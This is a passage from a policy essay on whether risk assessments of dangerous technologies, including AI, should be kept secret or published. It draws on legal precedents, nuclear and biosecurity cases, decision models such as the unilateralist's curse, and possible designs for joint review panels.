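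That law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart thought the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A paper on a faster way to train AI models would rarely meet that test. Harm would occur only if somebody used the method to build a dangerous system, perhaps years later, and the same method might also improve medical software. The *Progressive* injunction is the best precedent for the government, but it concerned a design for one weapon and no higher court reviewed it.

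Courts have also considered restrictions on publishing computer code. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeal panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion and no duty to get a prompt decision from a judge. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. A scheme with narrow definitions, short deadlines and a quick court hearing would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

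The government would probably have a stronger legal case for restricting publication of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, than for restricting a research paper, which is much closer to ordinary speech. In 2001 another appeal court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. People can run a model's weights but learn almost nothing from reading them.

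Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who studied the legal limits on governing AI research, also treat free speech as one of the main grounds on which companies could challenge such laws. They think careful drafting could meet the objection. Defining the research the laws cover would be difficult, however, because a method for training a dangerous model may also be used to train a translation program. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, rely on a few special materials and a fairly distinct body of physics.

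A secrecy law might also least affect the companies that build the most capable models, because they already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. It would more strongly affect university researchers and companies that publish their work, who are best placed to find mistakes in a developer's claims about safety.

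## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases differ most in who could read the evidence and how much of the assessment reached the public.

| Case | Who saw the evidence | Who could check the conclusion | Kept from the public | Error found, and by whom | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Weapons physicists | The same physicists; anyone from 1973 | The full calculation, until 1973 | None that changed the conclusion | The Trinity test went ahead |
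| Fallout | The AEC and its contractors, then public panels | Contractors at first, other scientists from about 1956 | Bomb designs and how the project obtained bones | RAND warned that its own first figures needed correcting | Partial test ban in 1963, for several reasons |
| Nuclear winter | Anyone, except for the war plans | Climate scientists in any country | War plans and Livermore's internal study | Other climate modellers found milder cooling | More research, but no announced change in nuclear policy |
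| Cleared academics on nuclear questions | Members of JASON and the academies' committee | Cleared reviewers | Test records and parts of the reports | None made public | The United States sought a full test ban in 1995 |
| Bird flu papers | The biosecurity board, journals and reviewers | Any virologist, after publication | The board's classified briefing | None that both sides accept | Full publication, then limits on funding |
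| Mirror bacteria | The 38 authors and readers of the open literature | Any scientist | Any details the authors cut | None so far | US ban on federal funding |
| National risk assessments | British officials and some outside experts; RAND in the United States | British review groups; any reader of RAND's report | Some British attack scores and the nuclear scenario | The Covid-19 inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic | Britain appointed outside review groups |
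| AI reports and METR's investigation | The international report's writers used published work; METR read OpenAI's records | Any reader for published work; the investigators for the records | Company test results and transcripts | METR noticed that OpenAI's first data set might be incomplete | OpenAI supplied more records |
| Classified AI tests | US security agencies | Officials with clearances | The benchmark, threshold and framework | Unknown | No published decision on any model |

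Critics could correct the nuclear winter models because they could read how the first one worked, but publication did not lead anyone to correct Britain's pandemic scenarios before Covid-19.

A lack of known errors in the secret assessments is weak evidence that they were correct. Few people could have found a mistake in the 1995 study of nuclear testing, and anyone who did might have had to keep it secret.

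### Openness as a source of strength

Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, argued against secrecy in technology in *The Weapon of Openness*. He took the title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that published information also helps a country's enemies, but thought the democracy would gain more in a long peacetime rivalry.

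His main argument is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder for organisations to correct. People can fix "ordinary" errors without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people protect "cherished" errors for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the side with more political strength usually wins.

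Kantrowitz found support in Admiral Inman's complaint about open research on codes. Inman feared that a few mathematicians with no access to NSA secrets would alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz pointed out that this was a danger only if those countries' secret agencies would otherwise have missed the weaknesses, in which case the NSA could miss things too.

Kantrowitz proposed "uncoupled" open programmes, in which academics study the same questions as a secret project but have no access to its secrets, so they cannot leak them. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, he would have kept the designs of decoy warheads secret but opened the basic science of telling decoys from real warheads. Nuclear winter research worked in much the same way, because climate scientists modelled an assumed war without seeing the actual war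 plans.

The historical evidence for Kantrowitz's view is thin. He observed that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies, but those societies had other advantages. He also thought secrecy became more corrupting with age, which was how he explained its success in new wartime organisations. The NSA's record counts against this theory. The agency was more than 20 years old in the mid-1970s, when it apparently already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes that academics published only around 1990. Like the Corson panel, Kantrowitz was thinking mainly of rival states, not of a small group that might misuse a single paper.

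### Holding some knowledge back

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) rejects a simple choice between openness and secrecy but holds that some biological knowledge is too dangerous to share freely. An attacker often needs several pieces of knowledge. The most hazardous piece is the one hardest to discover, which may be a practical technique that no paper describes. Information is also more dangerous if it can substitute for something the attacker lacks. When experts are unsure how serious a hazard is, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating the hazard would do more harm than overestimating it.

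Even a general warning can encourage someone to seek the weapons it warns about. According to historians and journalists, the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons, convinced Japan that they were worth having, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Publishing a ranking of threats carries the same risk.

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, and some experts feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues thought the case for publishing had to be stronger when the worst outcome was this bad. Other experts believed the paper had helped by prompting work on smallpox drugs.

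The other main example shows how caution can do harm. In 2013 scientists described what they believed was a new botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep anyone from using it to make a weapon, but this also left few laboratories able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had probably delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than the first team believed.

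Bostrom's position is also more moderate than his 2011 catalogue of information hazards might suggest, because the catalogue did not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he judged the short-term effects of greater openness mostly beneficial and the later effects more complex.

### Disclosure that favours defenders

Lewis and colleagues recommended releasing information in the way that most disadvantages people who would misuse it relative to those who would use it well. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether publication favors attackers or defenders. Attackers gain little from a paper they cannot use or whose contents they would have discovered anyway. Defenders gain only if somebody looks for a fix, an effective one exists, and it can reach the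 people at risk at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a company can often write a repair within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear weapons are a more difficult case still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

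According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. An expert may need only the idea from a publication, while a less skilled attacker needs working code.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing when the main worry about language models was fake news, and they left out all benefits of publication other than security.

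In practice these positions overlap. Kantrowitz would have hidden the decoy designs, and Lewis and colleagues leaned towards at least limited disclosure of the botulinum sequence. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace much of the disagreement about openness in AI to different beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restrictions work, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Putting numbers on these beliefs makes it easier to see where two people disagree.

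### A rule for deciding whether to publish

Let V be the value of full publication and f the share of that value that restricted release would keep. H is the harm from misuse, p its probability after full publication, and q its probability after restricted release. Full publication is then worth V − pH, and restricted release is worth fV − qH. It is better to publish in full if

(1 − f)V > (p − q)H

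The left side is the value lost by restricting the work, and the right side is the expected harm avoided. Take V = 100, f = 0.6, H = 10,000 and q = 0.002. These numbers are invented, as are the changes to them in this table:

| Assumption | Value lost by restricting | Expected harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.005 | 40 | 30 | Publish |
| p = 0.007 | 40 | 50 | Restrict |
| p = 0.007, with a 30% chance of independent discovery | 40 | 35 | Publish |
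| p = 0.007, and open review catches more errors | 60 | 50 | Publish |
| p = 0.005, but the harm is 15,000 | 40 | 45 | Restrict |
| p = 0.007, and the only alternative is total suppression | 100 | 70 at most | Publish |

If attackers would discover the method themselves, restricting it achieves nothing. A 30 per cent chance of this reduces the harm avoided by 30 per cent, from 50 to 35. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against relying too much on this argument, because a state may be able to repeat a discovery that weaker groups could not. They also think scientists should ignore the chance that a colleague will publish the same result, because if every scientist counted on the others to publish, nobody would hold anything back.

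Secrecy can do more damage when it leaves an error undetected. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, which would do 400 units of damage if nobody found it. If open review raises the chance of catching it from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected benefit of publication rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 units, assuming V does not already include the value of finding errors. The mistake may also be in the estimate of harm, H. The botulinum scientists overestimated the danger, but if the harm has been underestimated, restriction can be the better choice, as it is when H is really 15,000.

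The last row resembles the bird flu board's problem. If nobody can manage a list of approved readers, the only options are full publication and suppression. Suppression keeps none of the value, and in this example publishing is the better choice even if suppression would prevent all misuse.

The rule is weak because nobody knows p accurately enough. In the basic example, the two sides are equal at p = 0.006, and no expert can reliably tell 0.005 from 0.007 for an attack that has never happened. The published estimates for a laboratory-made flu pandemic were much further apart than that. The rule is more useful for finding which number a decision depends on than for making the decision.

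The choice between secrecy and openness also depends on timing. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can release a finding later but cannot take it back once released. This is a reason to wait if somebody will use the delay to improve the estimate, but a poor reason to delay a warning while other researchers continue the work that creates the danger.

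### The unilateralist's curse

The rule assumes that one person or body decides. Often several people hold the same finding, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this produces too many releases even if everyone is trying to serve the common good. If each of N people independently has a probability w of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

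1 − (1 − w)^N

With w = 10 per cent, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, for five people and 65 per cent for ten. The most optimistic person in the group decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win the auction.

One remedy is for each holder to demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a simple case in which the true value of publishing and each holder's error in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two holders, each should publish only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

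The holders can also agree to let somebody else decide. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), notes that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because only one person's error would then count. A more sensible way to do this is to defer to laws or established institutions.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, and any of them can block a paper, a harmless paper has a 41 per cent chance of being stopped. If they decide by majority vote, at least three must wrongly object, and the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. Majority voting reduces the risk of wrongly publishing in the same way. But these figures assume independent errors, and reviewers who have heard the same briefing may all make the same mistake.

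The critique *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They count the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* as a case of unilateral action, but think it may be too soon to say whether it did more harm than good. Their model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public. If a company hides a test result to protect its sales, an employee who releases it may be correcting the group's bias.

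### When rivals know each other's progress

Even an assessment that contains no usable method can reveal how far a country has got with a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled whether such knowledge makes a disaster more or less likely in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

In their model, two states race to build a new military technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

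e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when m = 1 and 73 per cent when m = 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. The loser prefers its rival's success to a disaster, by an amount that depends on the enmity between the two states.

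When both sides' capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little to gain by cutting safety. States that learn they are close may cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than each side knowing only its own capability, except in highly decisive races. In their main simulation, with strong enmity, this changed at a decisiveness of m = 6. They also found that states that knew neither side's capability were at least as safe as states that each knew only their own.

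Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better public information might have prevented that rush. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik made a close competition more intense. These examples do not test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that Teller urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb, although Ellsberg knew of no evidence that Teller did so.

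The model assumes that states know how much danger they accept when they cut safety, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of a risk assessment. Real governments may need an assessment to learn how much danger they are accepting. The model therefore applies better to publishing an AI system's score on a cyber test than to publishing a study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If both sides learned that a technology was more dangerous than they had thought, they might slow down even in a close race.

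### Designs for a standing joint assessment

Universities and governments that want to assess risks together for many years first have to decide who will read the restricted evidence.

| Design | Nearest existing example | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel | JASON | The reasoning in a public summary | It excludes most foreign experts |
| Two-version report | Britain's risk assessment and public register | The shorter text | Readers cannot tell whether the missing part changes the answer |
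| Open panel with confidential evidence | The Dutch analysts' network | The method, scenarios and scores | The panel has to trust whoever holds the evidence |

A cleared panel makes most sense when secret evidence largely determines the answer and the panel's members can test that evidence against known science, as JASON could with nuclear test records. A sponsor could also fund one of Kantrowitz's uncoupled programmes by giving an open group the same question without the secrets. If the two answers differed greatly, either the secret evidence mattered or somebody had made a mistake. The sponsor would have to check that publishing both answers did not reveal the secret, much as Bethe tried to do with Morrison's help.

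The two-version report is better when the argument still holds without the secret material. Its authors could make the shorter version more useful by stating, for each conclusion, whether restricted evidence raised the estimate, lowered it or made no difference. The academies' nuclear committee came close to doing this when it reported that classified briefings had given it no reason to change its earlier conclusions.

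An open panel could put written questions to an intelligence agency or company and publish the questions with whatever answers it was allowed to release. Foreign scientists could take part. But the agency or company could answer selectively, so an independent person with full access would need to compare a sample of the answers with the original records.

Any of these panels should agree on publication terms before it starts work. At a National Academies workshop in April 2025, the virologist Michael Imperiale said that the publication stage was far too late to make biosecurity decisions. By then several people may already have copies, as happened with the bird flu papers.

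Three further rules could make any of the designs easier to check.

Under dated declassification, the panel would set a release date for each restricted part when it wrote the report. American officials already have to do this for ordinary classified documents, usually with a 25-year limit, but the limit does not apply to Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. The ignition report stayed secret for 26 years. Late release cannot improve the original decision, but it lets outsiders check how accurate the panel's estimates were. Probabilities and assumptions could be released automatically. Technical methods should get a fresh review first, because a method that few people can use today may be easy to use in 20 years. Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI laboratories store time-stamped findings in private repositories. A panel could do the same to prove later that it had not altered its estimates.

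The rules of the *International AI Safety Report* already allow panel members to record objections, and outsiders could see from the bird flu board's split vote that its experts disagreed. A standing panel could also publish each member's probability estimate anonymously. If the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, readers would learn more from that range than from an agreed figure of 1 per cent. Publishing the estimates would usually reveal very little secret information, although members might have to keep their reasons restricted.

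An appeal would let someone other than the official who withheld a passage review the decision. The United States has an interagency panel that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document, but its members all represent parts of the government. An appeal body for a joint assessment could include cleared scientists who do not depend on the sponsor, and decide by majority vote within a fixed time. Giving every member a veto would recreate the problem of the five reviewers. Whittlestone and Ovadya similarly argue that a well-established process in AI could stop laboratories from using the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. People can appeal only if they know something is missing, so the panel would also have to list what it had withheld and why, as the US government did in the AI testing lawsuit.
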